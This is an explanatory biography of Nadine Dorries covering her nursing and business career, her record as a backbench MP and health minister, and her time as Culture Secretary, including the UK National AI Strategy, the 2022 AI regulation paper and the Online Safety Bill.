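# Nadine Dorries: from nurse and Mid Bedfordshire MP to Culture Secretary

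## Nurse, business owner, MP and health minister, 1975 to September 2021

Nadine Dorries, born in Liverpool in 1957, is a British author and former Conservative politician. She was the MP for Mid Bedfordshire, a safe Conservative seat north of London, from May 2005 to August 2023. Boris Johnson made her a junior health minister when he became prime minister in July 2019 and promoted her in May 2020. In September 2021 he brought her into the Cabinet to run the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which she led for a year.

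A member of Parliament (MP) represents a constituency, the area whose voters elect them. An MP's majority is the number of votes by which they beat the runner-up. A backbencher is an MP who holds no government post and is not an official party spokesperson. An MP who loses the whip, meaning membership of their party's group in Parliament, sits as an independent. The three ranks of minister, from lowest to highest, are parliamentary under-secretary, minister of state and secretary of state. A secretary of state heads a department and usually sits in the Cabinet. An MP who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, but few of these become law.

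### Nursing, Zambia and a childcare company

Dorries grew up on a council estate in the Liverpool area and began training as a nurse at Warrington General Hospital in 1975. It is unclear how long she nursed. According to a 2009 newspaper report, she was a nurse in Warrington and Liverpool from 1978 to 1981, while her 2001 CV as a parliamentary candidate listed Liverpool and London. In November 2020 she told the Commons that she was at the Warrington hospital "from 1975 until 1988". Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020) reprints the debate from Hansard, the official record. The 1988 date cannot be right, because she had held several other jobs by then. She may have meant 1978, when a three-year training begun in 1975 would have ended.

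In 1982 she became a medical representative for Ethicla. She spent 1983–84 in Zambia, where her husband, a mining engineer, ran a copper mine and she headed a community school. In 1987, back in England, she founded Company Kids Ltd, which provided day care for the children of working parents. She sold it in 1998 to BUPA, the private health company, and was a director there the following year. The government's official biography, *The Rt Hon Nadine Dorries*, summarises her early career in one sentence, listing her as a nurse, then a business owner, then a BUPA director.

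### Hazel Grove and Mid Bedfordshire

Dorries first stood for Parliament in Hazel Grove, near Manchester. The local Conservatives chose her as their candidate in spring 2000, under her maiden name, Nadine Bargery. The choice split the local party, which dropped her that August, but Conservative Central Office then imposed her as the candidate. At the June 2001 general election, the Liberal Democrat Andrew Stunell held the seat by 20,020 votes to her 11,585, according to UK Parliament's *UK general election results 1832–2019*.

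She then worked for three years as an adviser to Oliver Letwin, who was shadow home secretary and then shadow chancellor while the Conservatives were in opposition. Part of her job was to sort out his relations with the press.

The Conservative candidacy in Mid Bedfordshire opened up suddenly in 2005, when the sitting MP, Jonathan Sayeed, retired through ill health after a run of scandals. There are two versions of how Dorries won it. In her own, given in 2009, the party sent the local association a list of seventeen names about three weeks before the election, "about five" of them women. A long day of interviews cut the list to three, and she won outright on the first ballot. She said that knowing she had been chosen on "performance and merit" let her hold her head up in Parliament.

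*The Times* had reported a different shortlist, of twelve people, seven of them women, and said that senior Conservatives had let local members know they wanted a woman. In both versions she won on the first ballot, and *The Times* wrote that she won easily. The versions differ on how long the list was, whether most of the people on it were women, and whether headquarters tried to influence the result. The newspaper's account has the advantage of having been written that week. It casts doubt on her description of a contest in which her sex played no part, but it does not show that she lacked merit, since she beat six other women on the list.

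She won the seat in May 2005 with a majority of 11,355.

### Bills and votes from the back benches

Restricting abortion was her main cause as a backbencher, and she lost every important vote on it. In October 2006 she asked the Commons for leave to introduce a private member's bill that would have cut the time limit for most abortions from 24 weeks of pregnancy to 21 and imposed a ten-day "cooling-off" period with compulsory counselling. MPs refused by 187 votes to 108. In May 2008 she proposed a 20-week limit in an amendment to a government bill on fertility and embryo research. MPs rejected it by 332 votes to 190.

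In May 2011 she proposed a private member's bill that would have required schools to teach girls aged 13 to 16 about the benefits of sexual abstinence. The Commons voted by 67 to 61 to let her introduce it, but she withdrew it before its first full debate. In September 2011 she proposed an amendment to stop organisations that carry out abortions from also counselling women considering one, arguing that they had a financial interest in the women's decisions. MPs rejected it by 368 to 118, a much heavier defeat than the one in 2008.

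She did little committee work. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists seats on committees for education, science, energy and health. But by November 2008 she had attended 2% of the sessions of the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee, and she attended none held by the science committee that replaced it. From 2011 she also served, with a short break, on the panel of MPs who chair debates.

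In a 2010 inquiry, the MPs' standards watchdog criticised Dorries for a blog that would mislead constituents about how much time she spent among them. Her defence was "my blog is 70% fiction and 30% fact!", a remark critics have quoted at her ever since. Days later she partly retracted it, writing that everything on the blog was accurate except where she was on a given day, which she had disguised on police advice because of unwanted attention.

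### Cameron, the whip and the standards committee

Dorries never got on with David Cameron, the Conservative leader from 2005 and prime minister from 2010. She first backed his rival David Davis for the leadership, and she said Cameron stood for everything she had been suspicious of all her life. In 2007 she attacked him over grammar schools, and in April 2012 she called him and his chancellor, George Osborne, "two arrogant posh boys".

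So she had few friends at the top of the party when she left for the Australian jungle that November to appear in the reality television show *I'm a Celebrity... Get Me Out of Here!* She had not told the chairman of her local association or the Conservative chief whip, Sir George Young, who was responsible for party discipline, that she would be away from Parliament. The party suspended her from the parliamentary party on 6 November 2012. The series began five days later, and viewers voted her out first, on 21 November.

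Young met her on her return and asked her to rebuild her relationship with the party. She insisted that the whip had been suspended, not withdrawn, but the distinction had little practical effect. UK Parliament records her as an independent from 6 November 2012 to 8 May 2013. She got the whip back without conditions. Osborne reportedly objected, but the anti-EU party UKIP had taken council seats from the Conservatives the week before, and commentators thought she might defect to it if the Conservatives kept her out.

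The television fee caused more lasting trouble. Dorries refused to tell the parliamentary commissioner for standards what she had earned, citing a confidentiality clause in her contract with the broadcaster ITV. In November 2013 the cross-party Commons standards committee found that she had broken the MPs' code of conduct and should never have agreed to such a clause. It also rejected her claim that she did not have to declare eight payments for media work because they had gone to her company, Averbrook. She apologised to the House for two errors of judgement and afterwards declared £20,228 from the show.

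Brexit improved her position. She campaigned to leave the European Union in 2016 and, during the campaign, called on Cameron to resign. In 2018 she opposed Theresa May's withdrawal deal because, she said, it left Britain with "no voice, no votes". When Johnson, the best-known Leave campaigner, succeeded May, Dorries finally had a prime minister who wanted her in government.

### Health minister

Johnson appointed her parliamentary under-secretary at the Department of Health and Social Care on 27 July 2019, with responsibility for patient safety, suicide prevention and mental health. On 10 March 2020, she became the first MP to be diagnosed with COVID-19. She rose to minister of state on 6 May 2020 and kept the same responsibilities.

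Much of Dorries's patient-safety work was answering for harm done long before she became a minister. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who was by then in prison, had operated on patients needlessly in both NHS and private hospitals. Bishop Graham James's inquiry reported on 4 February 2020, and Dorries gave the Commons the figures the same day, in the statement transcribed in Street Guide's *Paterson Inquiry* (2020). Paterson had seen 6,617 private patients between 1997 and 2011 and operated on 4,077 of them. At his NHS trust he had seen 4,424 people, of whom 1,207 had mastectomies. Dorries apologised on behalf of the government and the NHS and promised a full response within a few months.

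When MPs questioned Dorries that afternoon, two of them wanted the planned Health Service Safety Investigations Body, which was to investigate safety failures in the NHS, to cover private hospitals as well. Dorries said she saw no role for it there, because private treatment was "a matter of personal choice". After the Conservative MP Jeremy Wright pointed out that four of the six whistleblowers in the Paterson case had faced investigations of their fitness to practise, she promised that whistleblowers would face no such investigations. This was a bold promise, because the General Medical Council, which investigates doctors, is independent of government.

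The full response took longer than a few months. On 28 April 2020 she paused the work because the pandemic had taken the staff and money it needed, as she explained in UK Parliament's *Delay in the Government's Response to the Paterson Inquiry* (2020). An initial response on 23 March 2021, UK Parliament's *Update on the Government's response to the Independent Inquiry into the Issues* (2021), covered five of the fifteen recommendations. It mostly reported other bodies' work. The General Medical Council had issued new guidance on consent, and the two hospital groups had contacted roughly 4,400 and 5,500 former patients. The update also shows that the government now meant to extend the safety investigators' remit to private providers, which she had seen no need for a year earlier. The government responded to all fifteen recommendations in December 2021, after she had left the department.

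#### The Cumberlege review

The second big report concerned three treatments given mainly to women. Primodos was a hormone-based pregnancy test that families blamed for miscarriages and birth defects. Sodium valproate is an epilepsy drug that can harm a child in the womb. Surgeons had used the third, vaginal mesh implants, to treat prolapse and incontinence, sometimes with crippling results. Baroness Cumberlege's review of all three came out on 8 July 2020. The next day, in a statement on the review, Dorries apologised to the women and their families for how long the health system had taken to listen. She said the testimonies had left her shocked and "incredibly angry".

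The government took another year to decide what to do about it. Her interim reply of January 2021, *Update on the government's response to the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review*, accepted the central recommendation, a patient safety commissioner independent of the NHS. Ministers wrote the post into the Medicines and Medical Devices Act, which became law the following month. The update ruled out a new agency to compensate people harmed by medicines and devices. Separate payment schemes for the three groups of patients remained "under consideration".

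In July 2021 the government also rejected those schemes. It accepted four of the review's nine main recommendations in full, one in principle and two in part, and rejected the two about redress. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), Dorries argued that ministers could already pay redress in particular cases and that an agency would not make products any safer. She said the government would not set up the three schemes because its priority was to improve the safety of medicines and devices in future.

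The first argument at least addresses the proposal. The last is hard to accept, because the schemes were meant to pay for the care of people already harmed, and safer products in future do nothing for them. MPs who signed a critical motion, published by UK Parliament, complained that there was no offer of compensation for any of the victims. It is impossible to tell how far the refusal was her own decision. Sajid Javid, her secretary of state, co-signed the foreword to the UK government's *Government response to the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review* (2021), and a minister of state would not normally make such an expensive decision.

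#### Deaths in Essex

Dorries was much more clearly responsible for the Essex inquiry. Matthew Leahy, aged 20, died in November 2012, about a week after doctors had him detained at the Linden Centre, a mental health unit in Chelmsford. His mother, Melanie Leahy, spent years pressing for a statutory public inquiry, which can compel witnesses to give evidence on oath, and 105,580 people signed her petition. Dorries at first resisted. According to Leahy, she told a Commons committee in October 2019 that a public inquiry was not the right response to two cases. An MP read out Leahy's account when Parliament debated the petition on 30 November 2020.

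By the time of that debate she had met Leahy and other families and changed her mind about holding an inquiry, though not about its legal form. She announced an independent inquiry, without statutory powers, into events at the Linden Centre since 2000 (Parallel Parliament, *Deaths in Mental Health Care*, 2020). She said she had chosen this route "so that we can move quickly". She argued that even a statutory inquiry cannot make witnesses incriminate themselves, and that professionals who stay away from a non-statutory one can still face consequences, citing the Paterson inquiry, which had reported two doctors to the General Medical Council for refusing to give evidence. She also thought that a less formal inquiry could work more closely with the families.

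The Labour MP Barbara Keeley told Dorries that she was being too hasty and that Leahy was not satisfied. The Independent's *New inquiry to examine NHS mental health deaths over two decades* called the decision a blow to families who had wanted the power to compel. But James Cartlidge, a Conservative who spoke for another bereaved family, feared that a statutory inquiry would take many months to set up.

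On 21 January 2021 Dorries widened the inquiry from one unit to inpatient deaths across three Essex NHS trusts between 2000 and 2020, and named the psychiatrist Dr Geraldine Strathdee as its chair. The inquiry was due to report in spring 2023. Opponents challenged its non-statutory form in court and lost, as the Lampard Inquiry's *Explanatory Note* records.

They were right about the witnesses. In January 2023 Strathdee disclosed that only 11 of 14,000 staff had agreed to attend evidence sessions, a figure reported by the mental health charity Mind, and that the inquiry could not meet its terms of reference. Later that year, on Strathdee's advice, the then health secretary, Steve Barclay, gave the inquiry statutory powers, which the government announced in *Government acts to improve patient safety in mental health care*. It continues as the Lampard Inquiry. Dorries had chosen the weaker,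 non-statutory form because it was meant to be faster, but that choice delayed the families by about two years.

#### Reforming the Mental Health Act

Dorries was more an advocate than an author of reforms to the Mental Health Act 1983, the law under which doctors can detain and treat people against their will. The psychiatrist Sir Simon Wessely had reviewed the Act for Theresa May's government. Street Guide's *Mental Health Act Reform* (2021) shows that Matt Hancock, then health secretary, presented the resulting White Paper (a document of proposals for new law) to the Commons on 13 January 2021 and thanked Dorries for her work on it. A 14-week consultation followed.

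She made the fullest case for the plans in June 2021, in a debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Reform of the Mental Health Act* (2021). Detentions were rising, and Black people were four times as likely as white people to be detained and ten times as likely to be put on a community treatment order, which sets conditions on patients after they leave hospital. The White Paper proposed to give legal force to patients' care plans and advance wishes and to make it easier to challenge a detention before a tribunal. It would also limit the power to detain people solely because of autism or a learning disability.

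The change she said mattered most to her personally would let patients choose the person who looks after their interests. She overstated the problem when she told MPs that this role had until then gone to a detained woman's husband, father or next male relative. The 1983 Act puts a husband or wife first, then ranks other relatives by kinship and age, whatever their sex. But her underlying complaint was sound, because the law could give the role to a relative the patient barely knew or did not trust.

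None of this became law while she was at the department. *Mental Health Act reform consultation response* (Javid, 2021) reported on the consultation that July, and a draft bill appeared in June 2022, nine months after she left.

#### NHS staff and the pandemic

Dorries's relations with her old profession were uneasy. On 2 November 2020, with England about to enter a second lockdown, Labour's mental health spokeswoman, Rosena Allin-Khan, asked her several times whether she would meet to discuss a plan for the mental health of NHS and care staff. Dorries first treated the request as a matter for another minister, then said that a comprehensive package was already in place. Pressed for a yes or no, she gave neither. She effectively answered at the start of her closing speech, saying that "we won an election and that gives us the right" to decide policy, and that Labour should try harder at the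 next one, according to the transcript published by Parallel Parliament. This was a weak reason for refusing a meeting, since Allin-Khan had asked only for a discussion. Dorries then listed the support already available to staff, including an online course in psychological first aid that 90,000 frontline workers had taken.

The following March the government proposed a 1% pay rise for NHS staff, and Dorries defended it. She said the pandemic had put "unprecedented" pressure on the public finances, and that holding down pay would protect support for people on furlough, in which the state paid most of the wages of workers whose jobs had stopped. Nurses were angry at her suggestion that they would accept the offer, according to the nursing publisher RCNi's *Nadine Dorries becomes first person with nursing background to land cabinet role*. She joined the cabinet six months later, on 15 September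 2021.

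## Culture Secretary: the National AI Strategy and the first plans to regulate AI

Dorries took over DCMS from Oliver Dowden, who had run it since February 2020 and left to become co-chairman of the Conservative Party, as Information Age's *New DCMS minister Nadine Dorries opens London Tech Week 2021* (2021) reported. The department was responsible for telecoms, data protection and the regulation of online platforms, as well as the arts, museums, broadcasting, sport, tourism and gambling. It shared responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) with the business department. Its head is usually known as the Culture Secretary, though Dorries called herself the Digital Secretary when she spoke to technology companies.

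Dorries opened London Tech Week on 20 September 2021, five days into the job. In the published text of her speech, *Digital Secretary Nadine Dorries' London Tech Week keynote speech* (2021), she called herself a "newbie", promised to listen to the industry and said she knew it needed stable regulation. The text does not mention AI. Two days later the government published the UK's first National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan which carried her name.

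### Who prepared the strategy

The idea came from the AI Council, a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector that had advised the government since 2019. In January 2021 it published a "roadmap" with 16 recommendations. The main one was that the government should write a national strategy. That March, Dowden promised a strategy before the end of the year as one of his ten priorities for technology, according to techUK's *DCMS announces UK AI Strategy to be published* (2021).

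The Office for AI, a unit shared by DCMS and the business department, then did most of the work on the strategy. At the launch, Chris Philp, the new junior minister for technology, said the office had led on the strategy and had spoken to "literally hundreds of organisations and individuals" (*Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, 2021). The AI Council also ran a survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

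Dorries almost certainly inherited the National AI Strategy as a finished document, because a week is too short to rewrite a paper of about sixty pages that commits half a dozen departments to action. She could in principle have held it back, and she was answerable for it as the minister who laid it before Parliament. But most of the credit or blame for its contents belongs to Dowden, the business secretary Kwasi Kwarteng, and their officials.

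In their joint foreword to the PDF version of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), Kwarteng and Dorries promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". In a written statement to the Commons, DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), Dorries called the strategy "a step change in the Government's approach to this transformative technology". Much of the rest of her statement repeats the foreword word for word, including the claim that AI "will be central to how we drive growth and enrich lives", and neither text reveals much about her own views on AI.

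She left the launch to Philp, who had also been in his job for only a week. He said the government would "keep regulatory intervention to a minimum" and generally rely on existing structures. The press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, quotes him but not her.

### The three pillars

The government divided its plans into three "pillars". The first was investment in the AI "ecosystem", meaning the people, data, computing power and finance that researchers and companies need. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would start a National AI Research and Innovation Programme. The government would review whether the country had enough computing power. It would also open new visa routes, including one for graduates of leading universities around the world who had no job offer in Britain.

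The second pillar was to spread AI to every sector and region. The Office for AI and UKRI would run a joint programme for industries that made little use of AI, possibly including energy and farming. The Intellectual Property Office would consult on patents and copyright, including ways to make it easier to use copyright material to develop AI. The Ministry of Defence would publish its own AI strategy.

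The third was governance, where the main promise was a White Paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022. The government would also try out an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on international technical standards, and develop a standard for how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms.

Many of these were promises to publish, consult or review. The £2.3 billion that ministers quoted at the launch was what the government had put into AI since 2014. In an academic review of the strategy, Emre Kazim and colleagues read it mainly as a "signalling" document, intended to show investors and other governments the direction Britain planned to take. That seems right, and some supporters quoted in the government's own press release hinted at the same thing. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, said he was "excited to see how it translates into action". Jacqueline de Rojas,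 the president of the trade body techUK, said the government now had to focus on carrying out the strategy.

### What the strategy promised on long-term risk

The most surprising part of the strategy is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI system with broad abilities at or above human level. An AGI is "non-aligned" if its aims differ from those its makers intended.

The subject comes up twice. Near the beginning, the government noted that predictions of great advances in AI had often failed, and said that its first concern was existing systems. But it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to take the possibility of AGI seriously and to steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It added that long before any system "wakes up", AI could disrupt society as the car and the internet had.

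In the second passage, at the end of the governance chapter, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would mean for the UK and the world. It next discussed dangers that were already present, such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian states and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Three of the strategy's listed actions follow from this:

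- Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning", a regular search for coming developments, to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. This would include checking how much technical expertise the government had and whether research infrastructure would be worth having.
- Over a year or more, the government would work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

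These are promises to find things out. The passage includes no budget, no new safety body and no duty on companies to test their systems or tell the government what they are building. Nor did ministers say what they would do if the assessments turned out badly. The only enforceable power they mentioned came from the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them intervene in takeovers that could harm national security. The Act can keep an unsuitable buyer from taking over an AI company, but it doesn't stop a company with acceptable owners from building a system that behaves badly.

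Still, it was an unusually direct statement for a government to make in 2021, and it gave officials a reason to work on the problem. There is no sign that Dorries asked for the passage or helped draft it. She did not mention it in her statement to the Commons, where her only reference to safety was that the rules on AI should protect the public.

### What Dorries has said about AI

On 29 November 2021, Dorries opened the Future Tech Forum, a two-day international meeting at the Science Museum in London that Johnson had announced at the United Nations two years earlier. Dorries said in *Future Tech Forum* that "almost all experts" think machines will be more intelligent than humans within this century, but she named no experts and cited no survey.

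In this remark, Dorries was reporting what other people expected, and she did not call it a danger. She used it to explain why governments were "racing to set the rules" for technology. Her examples of what could go wrong were misinformation, online abuse, surveillance by authoritarian states and big companies crowding out competitors. She argued that problems with technology are hard to fix later, so governments should build in the right rules and values from the start. She did not extend this argument to advanced AI, though it would also apply there. In a separate comment on start-ups that day, she praised "world-class AI discovering new treatments for Covid-19".

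Dorries appears not to have discussed the risks of advanced AI in any column, book or interview. Her known remarks on AI as a technology come from official speeches, statements and forewords, which ministers rarely write alone. They do not show whether she worries about AI.

### The policy paper of July 2022

The White Paper on regulation did not appear in early 2022. On 18 July, eleven days after Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister, the government instead published a shorter policy paper, DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), and postponed the White Paper until later in the year.

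This time Dorries signed the foreword alone. She asked for regulation that was "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" and described the contents as "our emerging thinking". She also made the accompanying statement to the Commons, DCMS's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The Office for AI produced the document, but Dorries took responsibility for it more clearly than for any other government AI document from her year in office.

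The paper settled how the government would regulate AI, which the strategy had left open. Since 2018 the government had held that each sector's regulator should deal with AI in that sector. The National AI Strategy defended this approach on the grounds that the risks depend on how people use AI and that existing regulators can act faster than Parliament can agree on a general law. But it admitted that regulators might contradict one another or leave gaps between them. It listed three options: remove some existing rules, keep the sector-by-sector approach, or add principles that apply to every sector.

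In July 2022 the government combined the last two. There would be no new AI law at first and no new AI regulator. Ministers would set out principles for the whole economy, and existing bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, would work out what these meant in their own fields. There were six:

- AI must be used safely.
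- It must be technically secure and work as its designers intended.
- It must be transparent and explainable to an appropriate degree. Where the stakes are high, a regulator might forbid decisions that nobody can explain, for example in a tribunal.
- Those who use it must consider fairness, which each regulator would define for its own sector.
- An identifiable person or company must be legally responsible for what it does.
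- People must have a way to contest its decisions or seek redress.

The government also declined to write a single definition of AI like the one in the European Union's proposed law. Instead, it named two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate. AI systems are adaptive, because they learn from data and their reasoning can be hard to explain, and autonomous, because they can act without a person controlling each step. Regulators would write more detailed definitions where they needed them.

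One worked example described a start-up with a customer-service product built on a large language model, a system that writes text in response to a prompt. The company wanted to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but held back because it could not tell what the rules were or what following them would cost. Under the proposed scheme, the regulators for those fields would each turn the six principles into specific requirements, such as a licence or a named person in charge, and would coordinate to avoid giving the company conflicting instructions. The company could then plan its products around the rules and spend less on lawyers.

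The approach depended on regulators applying the principles. These would have no legal force at first, and regulators would decide whether, when and how to apply them. Ministers wanted them to try guidance and voluntary measures first. The regulators also had unequal powers. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine a company that breaks data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law. Officials acknowledged this difference and that some regulators lacked staff who understood AI. They did not rule out legislation later.

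The method also fits badly with the concern about AGI. Regulators were to focus on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and leave low or hypothetical ones alone. That is sensible for a body that oversees medical devices or bank lending, but the danger from a non-aligned general system was hypothetical in 2022, and it would come from the system's general abilities, whichever sector used it. A scheme that regulates uses, through bodies that each cover one field or one kind of harm, has no obvious place for that danger.

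*UK's New Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulating AI* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, predicted that the light touch would please those in the industry who thought heavy rules held back innovation. But it also pointed out that many companies would have to follow the European Union's rules anyway, which might limit the benefit of looser British ones.

### The AI Action Plan

On the same day Dorries and Kwarteng published a progress report, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022). By then the government had published its standard for disclosing the use of algorithms and its defence AI strategy, and had started piloting the AI Standards Hub. It had also announced funding for up to 2,000 more scholarships on courses that retrain graduates in AI and data science, and £117 million for centres that train doctoral students.

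Other commitments were late. The strategy had promised detailed and measurable plans before the end of 2021, but the government did not publish the action plan until July 2022, when it was still working on the measurements. The review of computing power, due within six months, had only recently begun.

The action plan was meant to track the government's promises, but it has nothing on long-term risk. There is no entry for the horizon scanning, which should have been in place by the spring, or for the work on catastrophic risks. Officials may have been doing this work without reporting it, particularly where it involved the security services, but readers could not tell from the plan whether the government had kept its promises on AGI.

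The public could comment on the policy paper until 26 September 2022, according to the UK Government's press release (2022), but Dorries left office earlier that month. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over AI policy from DCMS, published the White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), in March 2023 under Rishi Sunak, about a year late.

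Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026. The culture department regained "digital" in its title, but responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Institute for Government. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reported that the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet. On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

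## Culture Secretary: online safety, algorithms, the BBC and Channel 4

Dorries had much more influence on the Online Safety Bill than on the National AI Strategy. Dowden had published a draft of the bill in May 2021, after several years of work by officials, and a joint committee of MPs and peers was examining it when she took over. The Independent reported her claim that Dowden advised her on her first day to "kick the Online Safety Bill into the long grass". Her account is the only evidence for this, and it would have been odd advice from the minister who had published the draft. She says she told officials to get the bill through Parliament as quickly as possible.

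### Her evidence to the joint committee

On 4 November 2021 Dorries told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that the draft was "not my final word". The committee's transcript, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), shows that she was most interested in algorithms, by which she meant the software that chooses what people see online. As minister for suicide prevention she had met parents whose children had killed themselves. She said these children had not gone looking for the means to do so, but algorithms had led them to suicide chatrooms and to sites promoting anorexia or self-harm. She was confident that the communications regulator, Ofcom, would have the power to find out how such systems worked.

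She also reminded the companies that Ofcom would be able to fine them up to 10% of their global turnover. She thought Facebook had turned over £86 billion the year before. The figure was in dollars, so the maximum fine would have been about $8.6 billion.

Under the draft bill, senior managers could not face criminal liability until at least two years after it became law. Dorries called the delay "just nonsense" and said she was looking at three to six months instead. She argued that companies already knew what they were doing wrong and "could remove harmful algorithms tomorrow". She advised Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who worked for him, to "stay in the real world" and out of the metaverse, the virtual world their company was building.

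The draft bill made managers liable for failing to give Ofcom the information it asked for, but running a harmful algorithm was not itself a crime. Dorries made the threat sound broader when she told companies that named individuals would not face prosecution if the companies removed their harmful algorithms. An executive whose platform recommended harmful material to teenagers would not have faced prosecution under this part of the bill if they had answered Ofcom's questions fully and on time.

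She was more open about other weaknesses. She said the draft did not do enough to keep children off commercial pornography sites, and the version she introduced in March covered all such sites. The bill would hold platforms to their own terms and conditions, and she had repeatedly asked her officials what would happen if platforms rewrote them. Her answer was that advertisers and users would notice. That might restrain a company that depends on advertising from big brands but would do little to restrain a fringe site.

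The Scottish National Party MP John Nicolson spent part of the session on Dorries's own tweets, including one that called the broadcaster James O'Brien a "public school posh boy" and added a cruder insult. He said the tweets mattered because the bill gave the secretary of state so much power, including the power to make Ofcom change its codes of practice to reflect government policy. Ofcom's chief executive thought some of these powers were too strong. Dorries disagreed, but proposed a permanent joint committee to monitor how ministers used them.

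### How the bill worked

The *Online Safety Bill*, which Dorries introduced to the UK Parliament on 17 March 2022, applied mainly to search engines and to "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what others have posted. These range from Facebook to small hobby forums. The bill covered foreign companies if they had a significant number of British users, aimed their services at Britain, or posed a material risk of significant harm to people there. It exempted emails, text messages, one-to-one voice calls and articles by recognised news publishers.

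Every company in scope had to assess the risk of users encountering illegal content, taking its algorithms into account, and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. The bill listed "priority" offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and assisting suicide. User-to-user services needed systems designed to stop people from seeing content linked to these offences, and had to remove other illegal content quickly once they knew about it.

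Services that children were likely to use would have further duties. The secretary of state would name the most harmful kinds of legal content, and these services would have to prevent children of any age from seeing them, for example by checking users' ages. For other harmful content, they would have to protect the age groups at risk.

The duties on "legal but harmful" content for adults applied only to the largest platforms, known as Category 1. Ministers would list "priority" harms in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. The government gave self-harm, harassment and eating disorders as examples. A platform would have to assess the risk from each harm and state in its terms of service how it would treat such content. It could remove the content, restrict access to it, stop recommending it or even promote it, as long as it applied its policy consistently. It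 would also have to offer adults tools to see less of this content and to filter out users who had not verified their identity.

Ofcom would enforce these rules. It could demand any information it needed to do so, including data on how algorithms select and display posts, according to the UK government's *World-first online safety laws introduced in Parliament*. It could also interview staff, inspect premises and require a company to name a senior manager accountable for its reply to an information request.

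A company that ignored a demand for information would commit a crime punishable only by a fine, as would a named manager who had not taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. Prison terms of up to two years were reserved for knowingly or recklessly giving false information, or for deliberately suppressing, destroying or encrypting information to keep it from Ofcom. The press release obscured this distinction with a warning that executives whose companies failed to cooperate could face "prosecution or jail time". Under the plans in the release, managers would become liable two months after the bill became law, sooner than Dorries had suggested in November.

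If a company broke its safety duties, Ofcom could order it to fix the breach and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. Ofcom could then ask a court to make payment and advertising firms stop serving the company and, as a last resort, to make internet providers block the site. Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill Overview 2* (2022) expected the system not to start until about 2024, because Ofcom and ministers first had to write guidance and many regulations.

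### Following one post through the rules

Suppose a user of a large social network posts tips on hiding an eating disorder from family. The platform first has to consider whether the post is illegal. It probably isn't, so the duty to remove illegal content does not apply. If the post had encouraged someone to commit suicide, it would have been a priority offence, and the platform would have had to act regardless of its terms.

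If ministers have put eating-disorder content in the most harmful group, the platform needs a system designed to keep the post away from all users under 18. It must also have considered how quickly its recommendation software could spread such a post among them. The duty to keep content away from children covered only material harmful in itself, so it would not apply to a stream of diet posts that were each innocuous alone. The platform would still have a general duty to reduce risks to children.

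For adults, the answer depends on the platform's own terms. If the terms say the platform leaves such posts up but does not recommend them, the post can stay. If its software then recommends similar posts to thousands of adults, the platform is failing to apply its terms consistently, and Ofcom can demand data to find out why. If the terms say the platform recommends such posts, doing so complies with this duty. If the platform deletes the post, the author can complain.

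Dorries herself confused the bill's categories when she opened the second-reading debate on 19 April 2022. She gave inciting people to take their own lives as an example of legal but harmful behaviour. Later in the same speech, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), she correctly listed encouraging suicide among the priority offences.

### The argument over free speech

Dorries presented the bill as a defence of free speech. Writing on the website ConservativeHome that March, she called it wrong that "a handful of West Coast execs are the supreme arbiters of online speech", which Forrest (2022) quoted in *Nadine Dorries says Silicon Valley bosses decide who gets ‘cancelled’*. In the Commons she complained that Twitter had banned an American president but not the Taliban, and that YouTube had taken the radio station talkRADIO offline for 12 hours. Under the bill, elected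 politicians would decide which legal harms platforms had to address, users could appeal against removals, and the largest platforms would have to take account of the importance of journalism and political debate.

Her old ally David Davis called the bill a "censor's charter" (Hayward, *Is Nadine Dorries a free speech champion or censorship fanatic?*, 2022) and told MPs that July that it was "fundamentally mis-designed" (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*). Silkie Carlo, the head of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, argued in an article that the bill gave state backing to the platforms' own restrictive policies and let the secretary of state choose the priority harms (quoted in Left Foot Forward, *Right-Wing Watch*, 2022). The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thought the bill incoherent and wanted a sweeping overhaul (*UK*, 2022).

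Dorries replied that many critics had not read the bill. She said it focused on serious harm and would not stop adults from being offended. She had also narrowed the draft, which would have required platforms to judge for themselves whether other content was harmful. Under the revised bill, they would have to act only on harms that Parliament had approved, which the government said would remove the pressure to delete too much. When critics said the bill handed power to big technology companies, she answered that the companies already had "all the power in the world".

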